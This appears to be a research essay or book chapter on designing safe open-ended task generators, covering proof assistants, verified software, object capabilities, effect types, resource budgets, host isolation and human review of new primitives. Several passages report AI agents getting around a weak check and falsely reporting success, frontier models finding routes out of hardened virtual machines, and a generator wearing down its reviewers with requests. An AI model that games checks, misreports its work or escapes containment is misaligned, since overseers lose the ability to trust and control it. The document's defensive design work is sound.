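While working on the Fermat proof, Claude's agents built a library of 30,300 proved theorems, 29,500 of which they used in the final proof. They shared a graph of theorem statements, each with a description in ordinary language, and searched it for results to reuse and gaps to fill. The first attempts, without this system, broke down when the agents lost track of the project.

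LEGO-Prover was an earlier attempt to grow such a library, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that models almost never reused its lemmas. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes two processes. The first takes a competition problem with an informal proof, breaks the proof into steps, and proposes lemmas that would help. It then retrieves saved lemmas and writes a complete file for Isabelle. The second, called the evolver, tries to prove the proposed lemmas and rewrites saved ones in more general forms. A lemma from the evolver enters the library only if Isabelle verifies it and it isn't too similar to an existing one.

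The system saved 22,532 lemmas, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that only 1,233 of them were ever given to the model as input when it wrote a final proof. In their later study, they also looked for looser reuse, in which the model copies a lemma with small changes. Retrieved lemmas were no more likely to appear in two different solutions than lemmas the system had not retrieved.

Most of the library was therefore useless but harmless. A bad lemma takes up space or wastes an attempt, but it can't make a later proof wrong. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested lacked this protection.

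LEGO-Prover's rule for accepting a finished proof was weaker than comparator's. The file had to contain the problem's formal statement, pass Isabelle's checks, and avoid the keywords `sorry` and `oops`, which abandon a proof. Those conditions alone would not exclude a file that declared a convenient axiom, since Isabelle also lets users add axioms.

### The falling cost of verified software

Proof assistants can also check theorems about software, such as a theorem that a program never writes outside its own memory. Experts proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does exactly what its specification requires, but the work took them years.

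AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to try to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically converted each test into a formal statement, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. The proofs, written for the proof assistant Rocq, total about 180 million lines. Because the statements come from the tests, a function that no test calls remains unverified.

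Theorems about software also need a formal model of the machine that runs it. Anthropic and Theorem modelled RISC-V, a comparatively simple type of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar effort for x86, the far more complicated type in most PCs. According to Leip, people must still trust the checker, the processor model and the statements. The work on the first two is done once, because every later proof can reuse them. The published theorem assumes, among other things, that the program runs on one specific processor without outside interference.

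In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. They wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, or roughly 250 lines of proof per trusted line. A human guides the agent that writes the specifications, and the system accepts a proof only if the kernel checks it against the approved specifications.

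The approval step matters because proofs do not catch mistakes in the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that AI agents cut the cost of verified security software by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. Some defects still passed, including one in an encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters, and one agent got around a weak check and reported success. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that starts from a fixed trusted library. It warns that when an agent writes specifications as well as proofs, the checker's approval does not establish that the agent kept the intended claim.

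For an open-ended system, the best candidates for verification are the parts that stay the same, such as the sandbox and the interpreter. A single proof about a sandbox covers every task that runs inside it. The interpreter is unusually difficult to verify when the generator writes Python, because Python has no precise written definition. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied functions from CPython, the standard interpreter, into Lean, tested the copies against the original and proved facts about them. The accepted work covers 16% of CPython. It also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Memory corruption could defeat an allowlist, since a program made entirely of permitted operations might overwrite the data that enforces the list.

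### From theorems to tasks

A task generator could copy the LCF design directly. In the grid game, the designer could make `WinnableLevel` a protected type that only one function can create:

```
accept(level, moves):
    play the moves in the simulator
    if the player picks up the goal block:
        return level as a WinnableLevel
    otherwise:
        return an error
```

The generator may build levels with any saved functions, but it must submit a winning sequence of moves with each level, as a mathematician submits a proof. The level that `cell` walled off has no winning sequence, so it can never pass. A fixed program can therefore enforce "No level is impossible to win", which was previously a content rule that depended on someone's judgement. However, the generator can't submit a winnable level if it can't find the winning moves.

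This works because the simulator already determines what counts as winning. OMNI-EPIC has a rule that designs should do no harm to humans, but the simulator doesn't define harm. A designer could define it as hitting a simulated person with more than a certain force, and a checker could enforce that definition perfectly while still accepting a task that trains a robot to lock someone in a room.

Proof assistants and open-ended generators also differ in who writes the statements. People chose Fermat's Last Theorem, so checking the statement against Mathlib once was enough to establish what 13 million lines of proof proved. An open-ended generator writes a new statement for every task. OMNI-EPIC's `get_success` functions are formal versions of English descriptions, and some were as unfaithful as the theorem about 3ˣ. Requiring a person to approve every test would make the generator as slow as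 its reviewers. Dreaming in Code avoided much of this problem by using a fixed list of achievements, but the list also restricted the goals it could set.

Finally, a proof assistant has to guarantee only that its theorems are true, whereas a training task also changes the system that trains on it. Absolute Zero's models became less safe after training on coding problems that contained nothing explicitly harmful. One could prove that each program in those problems halts, stays in its sandbox and gives the right output. These proofs would not cover how the problems affect the model, and that effect seems hard to state formally.

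## What designers can hold fixed while the vocabulary grows

A proof kernel protects theorems by controlling which code can create them. Designers of task generators can put similar controls on files, networks and simulated worlds. They can restrict the objects that code receives, the effects its type allows, the work it may do, the machine it runs on and the primitives it may use.

### Permissions passed as objects

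Most programs start with more access than they need. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), Mark Miller compares two ways of copying a file on Unix. With `cp a.txt b.txt`, the program receives two names and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < a.txt > b.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which can copy one to the other without permission to open anything.

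An object capability is a reference to an object that also serves as permission to use it. In a language built on this idea, code can act on an object only if it holds a reference to it, and knowing the object's name is not enough. Code can have the reference from the start, get it by creating the object, or receive it from other code that has it.

Suppose the grid generator runs every saved function with a single argument, `map`, which can only place and clear blocks:

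```
def send_report(map):
    map.place("wall")
```

Despite its name, this function can't send anything. New code can't use `ignite` without a reference to it, and nothing the code can call supplies one. This holds for any number of saved functions, even malicious ones, because a function can pass on only the references it has. An allowlist of names would not give the same protection, because new code could make `place` refer to `ignite` and burn levels under an approved name.

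The protection fails if the designer passes in an object that can do too much. Voyager's skills already receive the player as an argument, `bot`, but that object includes raw calls such as `bot.dig` and `bot.chat`. The designers could instead pass a smaller object with only the approved functions, and run the code without Node.js's access to files and networks. This would enforce their instruction to avoid raw calls. `mineBlock` could still dig because it would keep a private reference to the full `bot`.

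Miller also distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes whatever code can get other objects to do for it. If `map` has a `save_as(name)` method that writes to any file, every level-building function can overwrite files, though none has direct access to the disk. Designers have to review what each object does on request. They also need a language that enforces the rule. Ordinary Python does not, because code can import modules and inspect the internals of objects it receives.

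### Types that record effects

A capability limits what code can do when it runs. An effect type lets a checker find out beforehand what the code might do. An ordinary type describes a function's inputs and outputs, and an effect type adds a list of effects, such as changing the map or using the network. A function's list includes the effects of everything it calls:

```
step                          effects: move
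turn                          effects: move
clear                         effects: remove
tidy  = step clear            effects: move, remove
sweep = tidy turn tidy        effects: move, remove
```

The type of `sweep` includes "remove", so a checker can keep this function out of beginners' levels without expanding its definition. The check works however deeply definitions are nested, provided the designers labelled the base primitives correctly.

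Broad labels make the check less useful. If "network" is a single effect, downloading a map and uploading a password have the same type. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of coding agents that sorts tools into four levels of risk: read-only, internal, write and execute. With only four levels, a tool that saves a note could have the same label as one that overwrites a customer database. Finer labels catch more, but people have to define and maintain them.

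A type system can also check a program that writes other programs. *Refined² Environment Classifiers* (Murase and Igarashi, August 2026) proves that if the type checker accepts a generator as one that produces stand-alone code of a given type, and the generator finishes, then its output is a complete program of that type. Checking the generator once therefore guarantees the type of every program it writes.

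The running example generates functions that raise a number to a fixed power. For the tenth power, the generator writes a function that multiplies ten copies of its input together, with no loop left in it. Given 2, it returns 1,024.

The difficult cases involve generators that store pieces of code for later. Suppose a generator is writing a function with an input called `x`. If it stores the fragment `x` and reuses it after the function has ended, the fragment refers to a variable that no longer exists. Murase and Igarashi's types record where in the program each fragment is valid, so their checker rejects this generator before it runs. They also found that an earlier type system for a similar language accepts programs with this error. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote much of their 66,201-line Rocq proof.

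The theorem covers stand-alone code. A second version of the power generator writes shorter programs by calling a saved function, `sqr`, which squares a number. These programs are not stand-alone because they work only where `sqr` is available. A separate theorem guarantees that such code, when run in place, either produces a value of the right type or runs out of its allotted steps.

Neither theorem guarantees that the generated function computes the right power, since every function from integers to integers has the same type. The types in this system also do not record effects. The checker cannot accept a language model that writes Python as a generator, so a designer who uses one has to type-check each program it writes.

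### Budgets on executed work

A cap on executed work counts the work done by every new function toward the same limit, so adding functions doesn't bypass it as it bypassed the cap on program length in the doubling example.

Talluri and colleagues give each agent six limits: iterations, tool calls, tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget. This is their example, with the remainder added:

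| | Iterations | Calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| One sub-agent | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Another | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| A third | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Left for the main agent | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The rule at every level is

```
agent's own spending + budgets of its sub-agents  ≤  agent's budget
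```

An agent with no sub-agents can't use more than its own budget. If every sub-agent stays within its budget, the rule keeps their parent's total within the parent's budget too. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the main agent, so the whole group stays within the original limits. Retries count against the same budget, so they can't multiply as they would in nested fishing skills that each allow ten attempts. The software can check how the budget is divided before calling any model. In the example, it would have to stop the main agent from making any tool calls of its own, since the sub-agents' budgets use up all 100.

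The proof assumes that each tool uses a fixed, known amount of resources. If that amount varies, Talluri and colleagues can guarantee only the expected total. Suppose a path-finding tool normally takes one second but takes ten minutes on an unusual map. An accounting system that counts every call as one second would not record the extra time. The host therefore has to measure actual time and memory use and stop the program when it reaches the limit.

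Stopping a program partway can also cause problems. A half-built map is easy to throw away, but a half-written file may be corrupt, and a robot may be holding something when its program stops. A budget also doesn't prevent harm that uses little of it. Deleting a folder can take one call and a fraction of a second. If the system can start new jobs with new budgets, the designer also needs to limit the total.

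### Limits in the host

If a machine has no network connection, no function the system saves can send a message from it. OpenAI now applies this limit by training its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk*. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the new policy followed a series of incidents.

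OpenAI also prepared for the isolation to fail. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. These measures limit how long a breach lasts, although a program can send a lot of data in 35 seconds.

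A host limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. The findings included ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. None of these required a new primitive in the task language. A designer therefore can't test a sandbox once and assume it will hold against every later model.

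Isolated agents also need local copies of any packages they use, and the protection ends when somebody copies their programs to another machine.

### Review of added primitives

The Ludii system for board games has separate routes for adding a function and adding a primitive. Piette, Soemers and colleagues describe it in *Ludii* (2020). Its game descriptions are built from words called ludemes, which stand for concepts such as a board, a move or a line of pieces. The rules of tic-tac-toe include these two lines:

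```
(play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))
(end  (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))
```

Games in Ludii are written in words called ludemes, which can state, for example, that players add a piece to any empty cell and that whoever makes a line of three wins. Each ludeme is implemented by a Java class. Ludii derives its grammar automatically from these classes, so a developer who adds a class also adds a word to the language. The author of a game can instead use `define` to name a group of existing words, which Ludii expands before it runs the game. A `define` is a function built from existing words, whereas a new class can contain anything that Java allows.

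Todd, Padula and colleagues built a game generator on this language in *GAVEL* (2024). GAVEL takes an existing game, removes one bracketed expression, and has a language model write a replacement. For example, it might replace `(is Line 3)` with another way to win. Software agents then play the new game to test its quality. If the model invented `(is Burning)`, Ludii could not run the game, because it has no such class. GAVEL can produce new games indefinitely, but its vocabulary grows only when a developer changes Ludii.

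Designers can require human approval for each new class rather than for each generated game. Reviewers can read the class's code, check which files and objects it uses, and label its effects before releasing it in a numbered version of the language.

Some requests for primitives don't need this review. Soemers and colleagues proved in 2022 that Ludii can describe an equivalent of any finite game, including games with chance and hidden information, so a requested rule may just be a shorter way to write something the language can already express. If the requester can write it as a `define`, it can go through the ordinary checks for functions.

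The gate does not prevent harmful combinations of approved words. Suppose reviewers of the grid game approve `ignite` because all the walls are stone and a fire stays in its cell. Later they approve `wind`, which moves whatever is in one cell to the next. Each word is safe under the conditions the reviewers had in mind, but together they let fire reach the player. Reviewers therefore have to consider `wind` alongside the existing vocabulary.

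### Rechecking functions that depend on a change

A function that passed every check can become unsafe without any change to its own text. Here are three functions in the grid language:

```
door = step
side = place(wall) step door place(wall) step
room = side turn side turn side turn side turn
```

`door` moves the cursor forward and leaves a gap. `side` builds a wall with one gap, and `room` puts four sides around a two-by-two-cell space. The player can leave through any of the four gaps.

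Suppose the system now replaces `door` with `place(wall) step`, perhaps because another level needed a closed door. Nobody edits `side` or `room`, but both change:

| Function | Calls | Walls before | Walls after | Gaps before | Gaps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `door` | nothing saved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `side` | `door` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| `room` | `side` | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

A player who starts inside the room can no longer get out. If the designer had capped each function at ten walls, `room` would now exceed the cap too, even though the system changed only `door`.

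To catch this, the library has to record which functions call which. When `door` changes, the software checks it first, then `side`, then `room`, and then every saved level that uses any of them. The order matters because the wall count for `room` depends on the new count for `side`. If the new `side` had the same wall count as the old one, the software could stop recounting there. It would still have to test the levels, because moving a wall can block a path without changing the count.

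The library can save a new version of a function under a new name, such as `door2`, instead of overwriting the old one. Existing callers keep using the old version, so their behavior doesn't change unexpectedly, but they also keep any bug that the new version fixes until somebody updates them.

Another approach is to check each finished program whenever the system reuses a skill. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) describes a coding agent that treats its saved skills as untrusted examples. The language model writes each new program as one complete file, which must pass checks of its syntax, undefined names, required interface, imports, execution and, where the task allows it, behavior. Later changes to a saved skill don't alter the finished file. In nine attempts at difficult tasks, the system passed the checks eight times, while a simpler method that had the model revise its own work never passed.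 However, this version saves the file to disk before checking it, and Iscan notes that controlling which programs the system accepts is different from controlling what it writes.

A change to the host, such as an update that alters what `step` does, means rechecking the whole library.

### A generator of navigation tasks

Suppose a company trains delivery robots in simulation and wants a generator that keeps producing new maps. Each map is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and the robot must get from a start to a goal without touching anyone walking around. The generator writes maps in a language with seven primitives: `step`, `turn`, `place(wall)`, `clear`, `person(route)`, `start` and `goal`. It may save functions but may not add primitives.

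1. A language model writes a map program. A type checker works out its effects, including those of any saved functions. Only the main program may use `start` and `goal`, once each, and no function may call itself.
2. The host runs the program in a new process, with no network connection and no permission to write to disk. It gives the program one object, `map`, which refuses to place anything outside the grid.
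3. The host stops the program after 20,000 operations, 100 megabytes of memory or one second, and throws away any unfinished map. It also limits the generator to 100,000 maps a day.
4. A fixed program looks for a safe route to the goal. Every person repeats a route of exactly 20 moves, so there are 2,500 × 20, or 50,000, combinations of robot position and time to search. A computer can do this quickly, and the generator doesn't need to supply a solution.
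5. The robot practises on the map. A fixed test counts an attempt as a success if the robot reaches the goal in time and touches nobody.
6. If the generator saves a function or changes one, the software checks it and everything that depends on it. Requests for new primitives go to a person.

If the generator saved `room` and later closed the room's doors, the software would recheck the saved maps and reject any with the robot trapped inside. A saved function called `contact_server` could still only edit a map. As long as the host and these fixed programs work correctly and nobody changes them, the generator cannot produce an unwinnable map or one with fire in it, however many functions it saves.

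The design still permits harmful tasks:

- The goal may be in the only doorway of a room with people inside, so the robot practises blocking their exit.
- In a corridor one cell wide, with one person ahead of the robot and another behind, the robot may be able to succeed only by following the first person closely.
- The walls may match the floor plan of a real bank or home, so the robot practises finding its way through that building.
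- The robot may pass within one cell of people on every trip, because the test counts only contact.

It also permits useless ones:

- The goal may be next to the start.
- Thousands of maps may differ only in areas that the robot can't reach.
- Every map in a long series may have the same solution, such as keeping to the right-hand wall.
- A winding corridor may need more than 1,200 moves, far more than the robot can learn at this stage.

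The designer can close some of these gaps with fixed rules. Software can treat the goal cell as a wall and check whether that cuts anyone off from the rest of the map. It can also ignore unreachable areas when it looks for duplicates, and drop maps on which the robot always succeeds or always fails. Copies of real buildings are harder to detect, because a grid of walls contains no information about whether the building exists.

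A language model could look for the remaining problems. Iscan's design sensibly lets such a judge reject a program that passed the fixed checks, but not approve one that failed them. A mistaken judge could then reject good maps or miss bad ones, but it could not let through an unwinnable one.

The designer should also watch how often each kind of map appears. Suppose blocked exits turn up once in a million maps, and then the generator saves a function that builds a room with people inside and a goal in the doorway. If one map in 100 now uses that function, a random sample of 1,000 maps would contain about ten blocked exits. Drawing a sample of that size after each addition to the library can reveal such a change, although it would probably miss a kind of map that appears once in 100,000.

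### The cost in creativity

Some researchers will object that a fixed base prevents the discoveries that make open-ended systems worth building. This generator will never produce stairs, slippery floors or doors with keys, though a system that could rewrite its simulator might.

Walls alone allow 2²⁵⁰⁰ different maps, a number with 753 digits, but most of these are clutter and none has stairs. Whether open-ended systems need new primitives is still in dispute, but this one clearly needs them if the company wants robots that can climb stairs.

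With the review gate, the company can add stairs when it has a reason to. If the robot has mastered most new maps and further practice no longer improves its performance in real buildings, the designers can look at where it fails and add what is missing. Review takes time and screens out some surprising ideas, because people tend to approve ideas whose value they already understand.

To keep more of the surprises, the company could run a second generator, allowed to change its own simulator, on an isolated machine with no robot attached. People would examine its inventions and move useful ones into the main language. This works only if the isolation holds, and OpenAI's tests found several ways isolation can fail. A small research model in a simple grid world is much easier to isolate than a frontier model with expert hacking skills.

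### The burden of review

The navigation design sends only new primitives to people. Software handles saved functions, even when they are overwritten as often as they were in SEAR's robot libraries. This spares people much of the work, which partly answers another objection, that they can't keep up with a machine that proposes changes all day.

Reviewing primitives still gets harder as the language grows, because each new one can interact with all the others. With 20 primitives, there are 190 pairs, and the next primitive adds 20 more. Capabilities can reduce the number of pairs that interact. If the 20 fall into four groups of five, and each group can affect only its own object, only the 40 pairs within groups can interact directly. This helps less in a physical simulator, where almost any object can collide with any other.

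A generator could also send reviewers so many requests that they get tired and approve some they shouldn't. The company can limit the generator to a few requests a week and require each to include examples of tasks that the current language can't express. If reviewers fall behind, the requests wait and the generator continues with the old vocabulary. But managers might respond to the delay by approving requests automatically, which would let the generator add primitives without review.
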